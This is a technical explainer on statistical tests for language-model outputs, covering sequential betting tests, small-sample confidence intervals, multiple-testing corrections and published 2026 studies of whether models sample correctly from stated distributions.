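For the same reason, low wealth at the end of a run doesn't support the claim. The coin may be fair, or the tester may have bet on the wrong alternative.

A tester who is unsure what to expect can split the money between bets. With half a unit on the 60% bet and half on the 80% bet, the total is always at least half of what the better bet would have earned alone. The better bet then needs to grow by a factor of 40 instead of 20, which takes about 14 flips at a true rate of 85% and 183 at 60%. The tester can also change the bet as results come in, as long as each bet is chosen before the next outcome is known. The tester cannot start again with a fresh unit after losing, because each new game adds another chance of a false rejection.

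### Early stopping and power

We can compare the 80% bet with a fixed-N exact test that uses 20 flips and refutes fairness at 15 or more heads. Both test only for an excess of heads, and in this comparison the betting stops after at most 20 flips.

| True rate of heads | Fixed test rejects | Betting rejects | Average flips when betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (claim true) | 2.1% | 2.6% | 19.8 |
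| 70% | 42% | 36% | 17.2 |
| 80% | 80% | 73% | 13.9 |
| 85% | 93% | 89% | 11.8 |

At a true rate of 85%, betting uses about 40% fewer flips but has around five percentage points less power. The lower power can change the result of a single run. Fifteen sevens in 20 calls refute the claim of "at least 90%" under the fixed rule, but a tester who bet on 70% would end with only 5.6 units, which doesn't refute the claim unless the wealth had reached 20 earlier in the run.

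A test that can stop at any time is usually somewhat less likely to reject a false claim by a given deadline than a test with a fixed sample size. Clerico and colleagues prove that when the claim and the alternative are each a single distribution and the deadline is fixed, no test based on e-values is more likely to reject the claim in time than the best fixed-N test with the same α. A betting strategy designed for the deadline can match that test, but only by giving up most of the early stopping.

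A betting test lets the tester continue after an inconclusive run. A run that ends with 8 units can resume the next day from 8 units, whereas adding calls to a fixed-N run that narrowly missed its cut-off and testing again would inflate the error rate. With the 80% bet and a true rate of 80%, eight more flips raise the power from 73% to 87%. The sequential test therefore suits a tester who doesn't know how large the departure is, or for whom each observation is expensive.

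When calls are cheap and the smallest important departure is known, a fixed N is simpler and more powerful. The run can still stop early, without changing the error rate, once no later answers could change the result. Under the rule "15 or fewer sevens in 20 calls", this happens at the fifth answer other than 7 or the sixteenth 7.

### Sequential tests of language models

Several papers from 2026 apply these methods to language models. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) tests a claim about an output distribution directly. Its method is for programs that draw many answers to one problem and choose the best. The method stops once the evidence shows that a single answer has a probability of at least one half. It keeps a separate wealth for each answer because nobody knows beforehand which one that will be. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems,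 a small Qwen model was 8.2 percentage points more accurate with this method than with best-of-N, which draws a fixed number of answers and keeps the one a scoring model rates highest. It also used a 61.7% smaller sampling budget. Of the answers it certified early, 94.5% were correct. The 5% guarantee covers only how often the model gives an answer, not whether that answer is correct, since a model can give a wrong answer most of the time.

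Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, estimate a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions. They bet against each possible accuracy as the questions are answered, and rule out a value once the wealth from betting against it reaches 1/α. The remaining values form a confidence sequence, a range that contains the true accuracy at every point in the run with probability at least 1 − α. An evaluator can therefore stop when the range is narrow enough. Hsu and Shekhar also use the records of earlier models to pick the most informative questions, but found that picking questions uniformly at random sometimes worked better.

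*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) gives the most detailed figures on label savings. Its method, SOLD, decides whether an update raised a model's accuracy by more than a stated tolerance, lowered it by more than that tolerance, or did neither. People label the answers to one prompt at a time, while a language model judge predicts the labels and helps choose the next prompt. The table shows how many labels other methods needed for each label that SOLD needed, in simulations and on MMLU-Pro, a large set of multiple-choice questions.

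| Method | Simulations | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompts, with the judge's predictions | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Random prompts, no judge | 2.45 | 5.41 |
| Neyman allocation | 6.49 | 9.47 |
| DISCERN, a method from another 2026 paper | 2.88 | 6.65 |

Neyman allocation, a standard way to make an estimate precise, does badly because it rarely picks prompts on which the judge is confident. To keep the estimate unbiased, it must give the few labels from those prompts a large weight. One surprising label could then wipe out the tester's wealth, so every bet has to be tiny, even if no such label ever appears.

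The first three methods in the table use the same betting and stopping rules as SOLD, so these ratios measure the benefit of choosing prompts well and using a judge, not of stopping early. Early stopping saves fewer labels the closer the true improvement is to the tolerance. On four comparisons in another dataset, EVOUNA, the true improvement exceeded the tolerance by only 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points, and labelling every relevant question would have taken 1.94 times as many labels as SOLD. No method reached a wrong decision in any of the 28,800 runs on the two real datasets.

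Betting doesn't protect against dependent answers. If a cache keeps returning copies of the first answer, then in half of all runs a tester using the 80% bet will reject a true claim of fairness after seven calls. Ville's inequality requires each bet to be fair given everything that came before, and a bet on a copied answer is not. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (Wang, 2026), which tests how models read stock-market charts through pay-per-call APIs, groups related answers into blocks and bets on whole blocks. This works if the blocks are independent, but a block of ten related answers then counts as one observation.

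## How rejections on small samples mislead

A significance level of 5% limits how often a test rejects a true claim. It doesn't limit what fraction of the test's rejections are wrong or make the observed share a good estimate of the true rate. The limit fails if the tester uses an unsuitable formula, picks the claim after seeing the answers, tests many claims at once, or repeatedly checks the results without having planned to. Small samples make most of these problems worse or harder to fix.

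### Error bars that are too short

Many evaluations report a 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible rates. If the method is sound, 95% of runs give a range that contains the true rate. An interval can also serve as a test, since a tester can reject any claimed rate outside it. The usual formula comes from the normal curve:

observed share ± 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) / N).

If all 20 answers are 7, the observed share is 1 and its estimated standard error is zero. The normal-approximation (Wald) interval therefore runs from 100% to 100% and excludes even a true rate of 99.9%.

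Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations to see how often such intervals miss the true rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1 and generated 200 sets of answers for each rate at sample sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100. At 100 answers, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The same set-up implies coverage of about 77% at 10 answers and 50% at 3. With 3 answers, half of the simulated runs are unanimous and get an interval of zero width.

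The bootstrap has the same weakness. It resamples the observed answers many times to see how much the share varies, but resampling 20 sevens always gives 20 sevens. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found bootstrap intervals overconfident nearly everywhere in simulations with fewer than 100 items, and strongly advises against using them at that size.

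Bowyer and colleagues discuss three better intervals for a single rate. The Wilson interval contains every rate p for which the observed share is within 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error computed from p instead of the observed share. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains every rate that an exact binomial test would not reject, with 2.5% allowed in each tail. The Bayesian interval is the middle 95% of the distribution obtained by first treating all rates as equally likely and then updating on the data. These are the intervals for 20 calls.

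| Method | After 14 sevens | After 20 sevens | Excludes a true rate of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal curve | 49.9% to 90.1% | 100% to 100% | in 12.4% of runs |
| Wilson | 48.1% to 85.5% | 83.9% to 100% | in 4.3% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 45.7% to 88.1% | 83.2% to 100% | in 1.1% |
| Bayesian | 47.8% to 85.4% | 83.9% to 99.9% | in 4.3% |

Testing "exactly 90%" with the normal interval therefore rejects the claim in 12.4% of runs when it is true, nearly always because all 20 answers were sevens. The formula can also err by not rejecting the claim. After 14 sevens, its interval still includes 90%, which the exact test rejects.

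Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval because Clopper–Pearson intervals are wider than necessary. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found both Wilson and Clopper–Pearson accurate with samples as small as 10. But the Wilson interval is accurate only on average over true rates. If the true rate is 99.2%, the interval from 20 calls excludes it in 15% of runs, because a single answer other than 7 is enough to push the interval below that rate. The Wilson interval works well for describing a result, but a verdict with a guaranteed error rate requires the exact test or the matching Clopper–Pearson interval. SciPy's binomtest function gives both intervals.

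Researchers agree less about how to compare two models on the same questions. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian method. In Arawjo's simulations of right-or-wrong answers, an older formula by Bonett and Price ran much faster and was more reliable in the worst cases.

### Exaggerated departures

Suppose a model asked for a coin toss outputs heads 60% of the time. The 20-call rule for "exactly half" then rejects the claim in about 13% of runs. Nearly 99% of those rejections come from samples with at least 15 heads (75%), the minimum needed to reject the claim for too many heads. A tester who rejects the claim and reports the observed share will therefore always overstate the bias.

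Larger samples reduce the problem. The last column shows the average apparent bias in runs with too many heads, divided by the true bias of 10 percentage points.

| Calls | Heads needed to reject | Power if the true rate is 60% | Average share of heads after rejection | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 13% | 78% | 2.8 times |
| 50 | 33 | 24% | 69% | 1.9 times |
| 100 | 61 | 46% | 64% | 1.4 times |
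| 200 | 115 | 79% | 61% | 1.1 times |

*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) defines the exaggeration ratio as the average factor by which a statistically significant estimate overstates the true effect. The ratio depends mainly on power, and Gelman and Carlin find that it becomes a problem when power is below about 50%. Below about 10%, significant results also have the wrong sign fairly often. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) puts the median power of a set of clinical trials at 13%. At that power, a significant result overstates the effect by a factor of about 2.9.

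Even a sample of thousands can be too small to detect a small difference reliably. Gelman and Carlin discuss a study of 2,972 people in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first-born children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents (p = 0.015). Other research on sex ratios suggests that the true difference is well under one percentage point. Even if it were a full point, a significant result from a study of this size would overstate it eightfold on average and would have the wrong sign 19% of the time. Comparisons of language models can have the same problem. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that exaggeration grows as test sets get smaller and as the models get closer in accuracy.

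A stricter significance level makes the exaggeration worse. At the 1% level, a test on 20 calls rejects fairness only at 17 or more heads (or 3 or fewer), so the smallest share of heads that counts as too many rises from 75% to 85%. Reporting an interval doesn't fully solve the problem. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) shows that 95% intervals contain the true value less than 95% of the time if people look only at significant results and power is below 50%. In the example, the Wilson interval contains the true rate of 60% in only 86% of the runs where the test rejects fairness.

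Gelman and Carlin propose a design calculation as a remedy. The tester assumes a plausible true rate, based on information from outside the run, and works out the power, the exaggeration ratio and the chance of a wrong sign. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a reply to their paper, argues that other tools work better. One is to state the smallest effect that could have been significant, which is 25 percentage points for 20 calls. Another is to test against a minimum effect that matters instead of exact equality. These tools don't conflict with a design calculation, and the smallest significant effect has the advantage of not requiring a guess at the true rate.

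A tester can also estimate a language model's rate again from a fresh set of calls, which is rarely practical in psychology. The second estimate is free of this bias if the tester reports it regardless of the result. The size of the second sample should not be based on the first estimate, though. About 25 calls are enough to detect a rate of 78% with 80% power, but detecting the true rate of 60% takes about 200.

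### Claims suggested by the data

A tester asks a model 50 times for a number from 1 to 100 and notices that 37 came up three times. This is weak evidence that the model favours 37, because the tester would have noticed any other number that came up three times. If the numbers are equally likely, the probability that at least one of them appears three or more times is 79%. The probability that 37 does so is 1.4%, but that is the relevant figure only if the tester chose 37 before seeing the answers.

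The figure of 1.4% applies only if the tester named 37 before the run. A tester who suspects that the model favours some number, but can't say which, should use the count of the most frequent number as the test statistic. If the draws are uniform, some number appears four or more times in about 15% of runs, and five or more times in 1.4%. Five appearances of any number are therefore about as surprising as three appearances of a number named in advance.

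Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, point out that this error can arise even when researchers perform only one analysis, if the data influenced which one they chose. The tester above tested only the number 37 but would have tested another number had the answers been different. The same applies to a tester who decides how to count invalid answers after seeing how they would affect the result, or chooses the direction of a one-sided test after seeing whether the count is high or low.

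In *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem*, Rubin (2017) considers adjusting the significance level, preregistration, repeating the analysis with other reasonable choices, and giving up the Neyman–Pearson approach. For language models, the most practical option is usually to write down the new claim and make new calls. Another 50 calls will show whether 37 appears at least three times again, and this time the 1.4% probability is correct. The first 50 calls can't count towards the second test, because the claim came from them.

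### Many claims at once

Zhao and colleagues tested models against 15 probability distributions, each at the 1% significance level. If the tests are independent, even a perfect sampler would fail at least one of them with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁵ = 14%.

Rejecting a model as unable to sample because it failed at least one of 15 tests would wrongly reject a perfect sampler 14% of the time. When each value came from a separate call, ten of the eleven models failed all 15 tests, which can't be explained by chance.

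The number of comparisons between models grows even faster. Arawjo gives the example of eight models and five prompts, which make 40 combinations and 780 pairs. If all 40 combinations performed equally well, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about 39 false positives.

The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of claims. With 15 claims and an α of 5%, the tester rejects a claim only if its p-value is 0.33% or less. The probability of at least one false rejection is then at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

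The Holm correction gives the same guarantee as the Bonferroni correction and never rejects fewer claims. For m claims, the tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with α/m, the second with α/(m − 1), and so on. The tester stops at the first p-value above its limit and rejects only the claims before it.

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
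|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1.2% | 1% | 1.25% | 2% |
| 1.5% | 1% | 1.67% | 3% |
| 3.0% | 1% | 2.5% | 4% |
| 20% | 1% | 5% | 5% |

Bonferroni rejects one claim and Holm rejects three. The last column shows the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which has a weaker guarantee. It finds the last p-value within its limit and rejects that claim and all those above it, four in total. With independent tests, it keeps the expected share of false rejections at 5% or less, but the chance of at least one false rejection can exceed 5%. This suits a tester screening many claims to decide which deserve a second run. Holm is better for someone who will announce every rejection as a finding.

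Any correction for multiple testing reduces power, which is already limited in small runs. With 20 calls per claim, a Bonferroni correction for 15 claims of "at least 90%" lowers the cut-off for rejection from 15 sevens to 13, and the power to detect a true rate of 70% falls from 76% to 39%. Raising power to 80% takes nearly 50 calls per claim, about twice as many as a single claim needs without the correction.

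Bonferroni and Holm are also stricter than necessary when the tests are strongly correlated, as they are when every model answers the same questions. Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf procedure for correlated p-values if there are at least 30 items. The procedure resamples the data to estimate how often the largest of several correlated statistics would be extreme by chance. A simpler way to preserve power is to name one main claim in the record before the run, test it at the full 5% level, and label everything else exploratory.

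### How many refutations are wrong

Suppose a company tests 100 claims of "at least 90%" after a model update. The true rate is exactly 90% for 90 of the claims and 80% for the other 10. With 20 calls per claim, the usual test, which rejects a true claim at most 5% of the time, rejects on average about 3.9 of the true claims and 3.7 of the false ones, so about half of the rejections are wrong. With 50 calls per claim, about 28% are wrong.

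The general formula, which Miller and Ulrich set out in a slightly different form, is

share of refutations that are wrong = (1 − π) × α / ((1 − π) × α + π × power),

where π is the share of tested claims that are false. For a significance level of 5%, it gives these results.

| Tested claims that are false | Power 80% | Power 50% | Power 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 9% | 20% |
| 10% | 36% | 47% | 69% |
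| 1% | 86% | 91% | 96% |

Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, uses the same arithmetic to argue that scientists who rely on the 5% level will often announce effects that don't exist. His main example, in which 10% of the tested drugs work, gives the 36% in the middle row. Loiselle and Ramchandra (2015), in *A counterview of 'An investigation of the false discovery rate'*, object to the 10%. With 80% power, the share of wrong rejections falls to 5% if scientists' hypotheses are right 55% of the time. Nobody can determine π from a single run, but a company with a long list of claims can estimate it from earlier rounds by repeating the refuted ones with much larger samples.

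Correcting for multiple claims is not designed to reduce the share of rejections that are wrong. As Colquhoun says in *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra (2015)*, that share is a concern even when there is only one experiment, in which case such corrections leave the p-value unchanged.

The formula treats all refutations alike, but those close to the cut-off are less reliable. In the company's list, 62% of claims with exactly 15 sevens are true, compared with only 13% of claims with 12 sevens. Colquhoun finds the same pattern in ordinary experiments. When half of the effects are real and power is near 80%, 26% of results with p-values just under 5% are false alarms, compared with 6% of all significant results.

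Whether a refutation is likely to be right also depends on how far the rates behind the true claims are above the claimed minimum. If the company's 90 true claims had rates of 97% instead of exactly 90%, nearly all the refutations would be right. An author can therefore make false refutations much less likely by setting the claimed minimum a little below the model's likely rate.

The company can also retest the refuted claims. About half of them are false, so the second run starts with a much higher share of false claims than the first. If the company makes another 20 calls per claim and keeps only the claims refuted both times, about 11% of the remaining refutations are wrong. Requiring a p-value of 0.1% or less, as Colquhoun advises, gives a similar share, about 10%, with a single run, but 20 calls then detect only 3% of the false claims, compared with 14% for the two runs. Both detection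 rates are low, so a company that wants to catch most of the false claims has to make more calls.

### Claims that survive

The opposite mistake is to treat a claim as confirmed because a test did not reject it, since tests on small samples fail to reject many false claims. Calling such a result a "pass" encourages this mistake. Zhao and colleagues count a distribution as passed when the p-value is above the significance level. For lists that the model Kimi-K2 wrote in a single response, two distributions passed at the 5% level, three at 1% and five at 0.5%. The same data looked like better performance at the lower levels because rejection required stronger evidence. To make passing harder, a tester has to increase the test's power or test the opposite claim.

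Reporting which rates the run has excluded is more informative. The tester repeats the exact test for every possible rate and notes where the test stops rejecting. These are the results for 20 calls, with a 5% level at each end.

| Sevens in 20 calls | Excludes rates below | Excludes rates above | Verdict on "at least 90%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 49% | 86% | refuted |
| 16 | 60% | 93% | not refuted |
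| 18 | 72% | 98% | not refuted |
| 20 | 86% | none | not refuted |

In the third row, 18 sevens are compatible with both "at least 90%" and a rate of 75%. Even 20 sevens don't establish the claim, because a model with a rate of 88% could have produced them. To establish it, we have to exclude every rate below 90%, which takes at least 29 calls even if every answer is 7. Jang and colleagues got 194 sevens in 200 calls to gpt-4o, which is enough because it excludes rates below about 94%.

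Failing to detect a difference between two prompts doesn't show that they are equivalent. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) compared prompts with and without worked examples for seven models on two datasets. The 95% interval for the difference included zero in 13 of the 14 comparisons, but the paper states that these intervals "do not establish equivalence between prompts". It adds that the 95% applies to each comparison separately, so a reader can't assume that all 14 intervals contain the true difference. To show that two prompts are equivalent, a tester has to say how large a difference would matter and exclude differences that large or larger.

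Different verdicts don't show that two models differ, either. If one model gives 15 sevens in 20 calls and another gives 16, the rule refutes the claim for the first model but not the second. One extra seven is no evidence that the models differ. To show that they do, one has to test the difference directly.

### Wording the verdict

A good verdict includes the claim, the count, the significance level, and the rates that the run excluded. The following wordings fit the kinds of results discussed so far.

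| Result | Wording it warrants | Wording to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| 14 sevens in 20 calls | "The run refuted 'at least 90%' at the 5% level (p = 1.1%). It excluded rates above 86%." | "The model answers 7 in 70% of calls." |
| 18 sevens in 20 calls | "The run did not refute 'at least 90%'. It excluded rates below 72%." | "The run confirmed the claim." |
| 194 sevens in 200 calls | "The run supports 'at least 90%'. It excluded rates below 94%." | "The rate is 97%." |
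| Five heads in five coin-toss calls | "No result of this run could have refuted 'exactly half' at the 5% level." | "The model passed." |
| 15 claims tested, smallest p-value 0.8% | "After correction for 15 claims, the run refuted none of them at the 5% level." | "The model failed one of the tests (p = 0.8%)." |
| 37 appears three times in 50 calls, and nobody had named it | "The model may favour 37. A new run will test this." | "The model favours 37 (p = 1.4%)." |
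| Two prompts, interval for the difference includes zero | "The run did not detect a difference. It excluded differences outside this interval." | "The prompts work equally well." |
| The parser check failed or the model version changed | "The run gives no verdict." | "The run did not refute the claim." |

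## Published tests of random choice by language models

Four studies from 2026 tested the claim that a model asked to draw from a stated distribution does so. Nearly every test refuted it, usually by a margin far too large to be due to chance. But the studies collected answers in different ways and set very different standards for passing, so they refuted different versions of the claim.

### One answer per call

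Jang and colleagues told gpt-4o to return option A with probability 0.7 and option B with probability 0.3, and made 200 separate calls at temperature 1. All 200 answers were A. A sampler that followed the instruction would produce this result with a probability of about 10⁻³¹, so the claim that the model follows it fails at any conventional significance level. When they swapped the two probabilities, all 200 answers were B, so in both tests the model always gave the option with the higher stated probability.

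They also asked gpt-4o for uniform random choices in five formats. The model favoured 42 and 7, answered heads in 85% of coin flips, and chose G in 47% of requests for a letter. Its decimals between 0 and 1 all fell between 0.27 and 0.76. The p-value was below 10⁻²⁴ for every format. The p-value for the range from 1 to 100 is inexact because each number had an expected count of only 2, but the inexactness hardly matters because 42 came up 155 times.

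These results refute uniformity for one model at one temperature, with one prompt per format. They don't show which number another model will favour. In the range 1 to 100, five other instruction-tuned models each favoured a different number (73, 47, 53, 42 and 1).

Zhao and colleagues tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions. They made 1,000 separate calls for each distribution, all at temperature 1. They used a chi-square test for the three discrete distributions and a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for the rest. Llama 4 Scout produced the only pass in 165 tests at the 1% level, on a choice between two outcomes with probabilities of 70% and 30%.

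The errors were also large. For the uniform distribution from 0 to 1, Zhao and colleagues report the average distance the answers would have to move to match the target. With 1,000 draws, a perfect sampler would score about 0.01. Eight of the eleven models scored between 0.15 and 0.20, and the other three scored above 0.20.

One of their applied tests is harder to interpret. They asked six models for 1,000 medical exam questions, one per call, and told them that the correct answers should be evenly distributed among A, B, C and D. GPT-4o made B the correct answer in 46.8% of questions and D in 5.5%. This refutes the claim that GPT-4o, given this prompt, makes each letter the correct answer equally often. But the answer to a single question can't be evenly distributed, so the instruction may be partly responsible for the skew.

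*UnpredictaBench* has 448 tasks, and its main results come from 100 separate calls per task. Some tasks name a distribution, and others describe a situation, show a random program or ask for a shuffled list. A model passes a task if a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test comparing its answers with 10,000 reference draws gives a p-value of at least 0.0001. The best of the 20 models, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, passed 32.6% of the tasks. GPT-4o passed 23.9%, GPT-5.4 15.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 4.7%.

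### Many answers in one response

When Zhao and colleagues used batch generation instead, 18 of the 165 lists passed, six of them from GPT-4o. In *UnpredictaBench*, Nemotron's pass rate on the text and code tasks rose from about 35% with single draws to 52% with ten values per call and 41% with 35 values per call. A small Llama model did worse with lists of either length than with single draws. The paper's statement that no model exceeds 40% therefore holds only for single draws.

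A pass on a list isn't equivalent to a pass on separate calls. The values in a list aren't independent, so the usual p-value isn't valid. Zhao and colleagues also based each verdict on a single response, so any claim about the lists that a model writes rests on a sample of one. GPT-4o passed six distributions with top-p at 1, two at 0.95 and none at 0.9. With one list per combination, the results don't show whether top-p caused the difference or GPT-4o's lists vary from one response to the next.

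A list can also match the target too well. Jang and colleagues asked gpt-4o for ten lists of 20 draws from the numbers 1 to 5, and each number appeared exactly 40 times in the 200 values. Uniform random sampling would produce this result in about 1 run in 29,000. The model seems to have used a quota for each number, which is useful for a balanced set of examples but not for random draws. As with lists that avoid repeats, only a test with both a lower and an upper cut-off would catch this.

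Zhao and colleagues report that accuracy falls as the number of samples grows, both within lists and across separate calls. This is plausible for lists, because errors can accumulate over a long response. But the output of a separate call doesn't depend on how many other calls the tester makes. If the distance from the target rises with the number of separate calls, the cause must be chance or a change in conditions during the run.

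### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

Jang and colleagues compared ten ways of prompting gpt-4o on five simple target distributions. In eight, they asked the model for one draw per call, with additions such as worked examples, a warning about the bias or a request to reason in steps. The average total variation distance from the target ranged from 0.43 to 0.52 for these prompts. In the other two, they asked the model to describe the distribution, either as a list of 20 examples or as a table of probabilities, and the average distance was 0.03 for both.

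One of the eight prompts shows why reasoning didn't help. It instructed the model to pick a random number u between 0 and 1 and convert it into an answer. For a 70/30 choice, u up to 0.7 means A and anything higher means B. This method is correct if u is uniform, but every value gpt-4o picked for this task was between 0.23 and 0.65, so the answer was always A.

Raising the temperature can't repair the 70/30 choice either. With the instruction in the prompt, the raw score of A exceeded that of B by 14.75, which makes A about 2.5 million times as probable at temperature 1. The temperature needed for a 70/30 split is

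14.75 / ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 17,

and OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. Without the instruction the difference was only 6.5, so asking for a 70/30 split made the model's answer even more predictable.

An accurate description is weak evidence in these tasks, because the prompt contained the target and the model could largely repeat it. Opinion surveys provide stronger evidence, because the model had to supply the distribution itself. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and had gpt-4o answer as 100 imaginary people. The average distance between the pooled answers and those of real respondents was 0.46. When they asked the model directly what share of people would choose each option, the average distance was 0.22. Matching the imaginary people to the actual respondents didn't improve the first method, and its distance was then 0.48.

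Describing the distribution is more accurate than sampling here, but a distance of 0.22 is still a substantial error. Not every model describes distributions better than it samples from them. Arabi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. For five of six types of distribution, it correctly named the type and its parameters for 90% to 100% of the targets. But when they asked it to write out possible answers with their probabilities, the median distance from the target was 0.71, about as bad as its draws.

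### What counts as a pass

The four studies use very different standards. The last column shows which observed shares of heads would meet each standard if the model were supposed to toss a fair coin.

| Study | Answers per target | Standard | Shares of heads that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | 200 | Total variation distance of at most 0.20 | 30% to 70% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1,000 | p-value above 0.01 | 46% to 54% |
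| *UnpredictaBench* | 100 | p-value of at least 0.0001 | about 28% to 72% |
| Arabi and colleagues | 500 | None (they report excess distance) | no cut-off |

A model with a true rate of 62% heads would pass *UnpredictaBench*'s test in about 98% of runs and almost never pass the test that Zhao and colleagues used. For continuous quantities, a model passes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with 100 answers and a p-value threshold of 0.0001 if the largest gap between the observed and target cumulative distributions is at most about 0.22. With 1,000 answers, 1,000 reference draws and a threshold of 0.01, the limit is about 0.07.

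Because the threshold is low, a perfect sampler would almost certainly pass all 448 tasks, but the test has little power to detect incorrect samplers. Suppose the target is a coin with an 80% chance of heads and the model always answers heads. The gap is 0.20, so the model passes, although a real coin with that bias would give 100 heads in a row only about twice in 10 billion runs. Some of the passes in *UnpredictaBench* may come from models that never vary their answer, which an exact binomial test would detect.

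The benchmark's shuffling tasks also don't fully test shuffling, because the main score depends only on which item comes first in the shuffled list. A model that chose the first item at random and always left the others in their original order would pass.

Pass rates in *UnpredictaBench* depend heavily on how many answers the test uses. The second column gives the approximate gap at which the test starts to reject.

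| Answers per task | Gap needed to reject | Nemotron 3 Super | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | impossible | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.66 | 89% | 88% | 77% |
| 20 | 0.48 | 77% | 63% | 34% |
| 50 | 0.31 | 52% | 31% | 9% |
| 100 | 0.22 | 33% | 15% | 5% |

A single answer can't fail this test, because even an absurd number has a p-value of about 0.02% against 10,000 reference draws, above the 0.01% threshold. The first row therefore doesn't confirm the paper's conclusion that every model can produce at least one plausible value. The percentages fall in the other rows mostly because the test becomes more powerful. Reporting only that Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 77% of tasks with ten answers each would give readers a far too favourable impression of it.

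A pass also depends on which errors a test can detect. In one of the extra runs by Zhao and colleagues, at temperature 1.2, GPT-4o's list of values from a normal distribution passed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, although the values would have to move by an average of 1.9 standard deviations to match the target. A few enormous values would explain this, because they greatly increase the average distance but hardly affect the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.

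### Before and after training

Instruction tuning further trains a base model, which only continues text, to follow requests. Jang and colleagues compared three models before and after instruction tuning, with 200 calls for each of five targets. These are the average distances from the target.

| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

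A perfect sampler would average about 0.04 with this many calls, so the base models are poor samplers too. The comparison also isn't quite fair, because the base models saw three worked examples in each prompt and the tuned models saw none. To separate the effect of tuning from that of the prompt, Jang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and gradually added the changes that tuning makes to a model's weights. For Qwen, the distance rose from 0.20 with none of the changes to 0.46 with all of them, and to 0.52 when they made the changes a quarter larger. Tuning itself therefore makes this model's sampling worse, although different prompts may account for part of the difference in the table.

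*UnpredictaBench* reports lower scores for tuned models than for base models. On the text and code tasks, the base versions of three small models passed 17%, 11% and 18%, and the tuned versions passed about 13%, 3% and 17%. The paper's text states that tuning improves pass rates slightly, but it seems to have reversed the sign of the differences.

More training can also reduce the error. Arabi and colleagues had their Qwen model answer each prompt 64 times and scored every answer by the formula

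2 × (target probability of the outcome − its share among the other 63 answers).

If B should appear 30% of the time, an answer of B scores 0.4 when 10% of the other answers are B and −0.4 when 50% are. Training makes high-scoring answers more probable, so the model's distribution moves towards the target. The table shows the median excess distance, which is zero for a perfect sampler. The first two rows leave out one type of distribution with many rare outcomes.

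| Targets | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Same types, new parameters | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| New types | 0.59 | 0.38 |

The training took about one hour on a single graphics processor and barely changed the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A more direct method, which trained the model on the correct probabilities, fitted the training targets better but lowered the model's score by 10 points on MMLU and by 23 points on a test of following instructions. Changes to prompting and decoding helped less. Even when Arabi and colleagues used the correct answer to choose the best temperature for each new target, they removed only 19% of the error, compared with 36% for their training.

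The trained model still doesn't sample from the stated distribution. When the prompt described a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, the model's probability of heads was 67.8% before training and 4.1% after. In 500 calls, the trained model would give about 20 heads, while the stated coin would give two or three, so a test would almost always refute the claim that the model matches the stated distribution exactly. Training did make the claim "within 0.05 of the stated distribution" true for this coin.

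### Results in the other direction

Some results favour the models. When Jang and colleagues tested the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B on a 70/30 choice, the distance from the target was 0.02, about what a perfect sampler would get with 200 draws. Llama 4 Scout passed a similar test with 1,000 calls. The title of the paper by Jang and colleagues says that instruction-tuned models "cannot" sample from distributions they can describe, which is too broad a claim to make about every model and every target. Their data support the narrower claim that such models usually fail, often completely.

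A report that a model chooses evenly needs as much scrutiny as a refutation, especially when there are many options. Suppose a model is asked for a four-digit PIN in 100 separate calls and gives 100 different PINs. This happens in 61% of runs if all 10,000 PINs are equally likely, but also in 37% of runs if the model uses only half of them, so the result hardly distinguishes the two cases. It is strong evidence against a model that uses only 1,000 PINs, which would avoid repeats in just 0.6% of runs. A tester who counts matching pairs needs about 430 calls to have 80% power to detect the model that uses half the PINs.

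### Models and settings still to test

The most recent models in these studies date from early 2026, so the results don't cover later ones. Arabi and colleagues found that larger untrained models were no better than their small one, and in *UnpredictaBench* a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters passed more tasks than GPT-5.4. A tester therefore can't assume that a newer or larger model samples better or worse.

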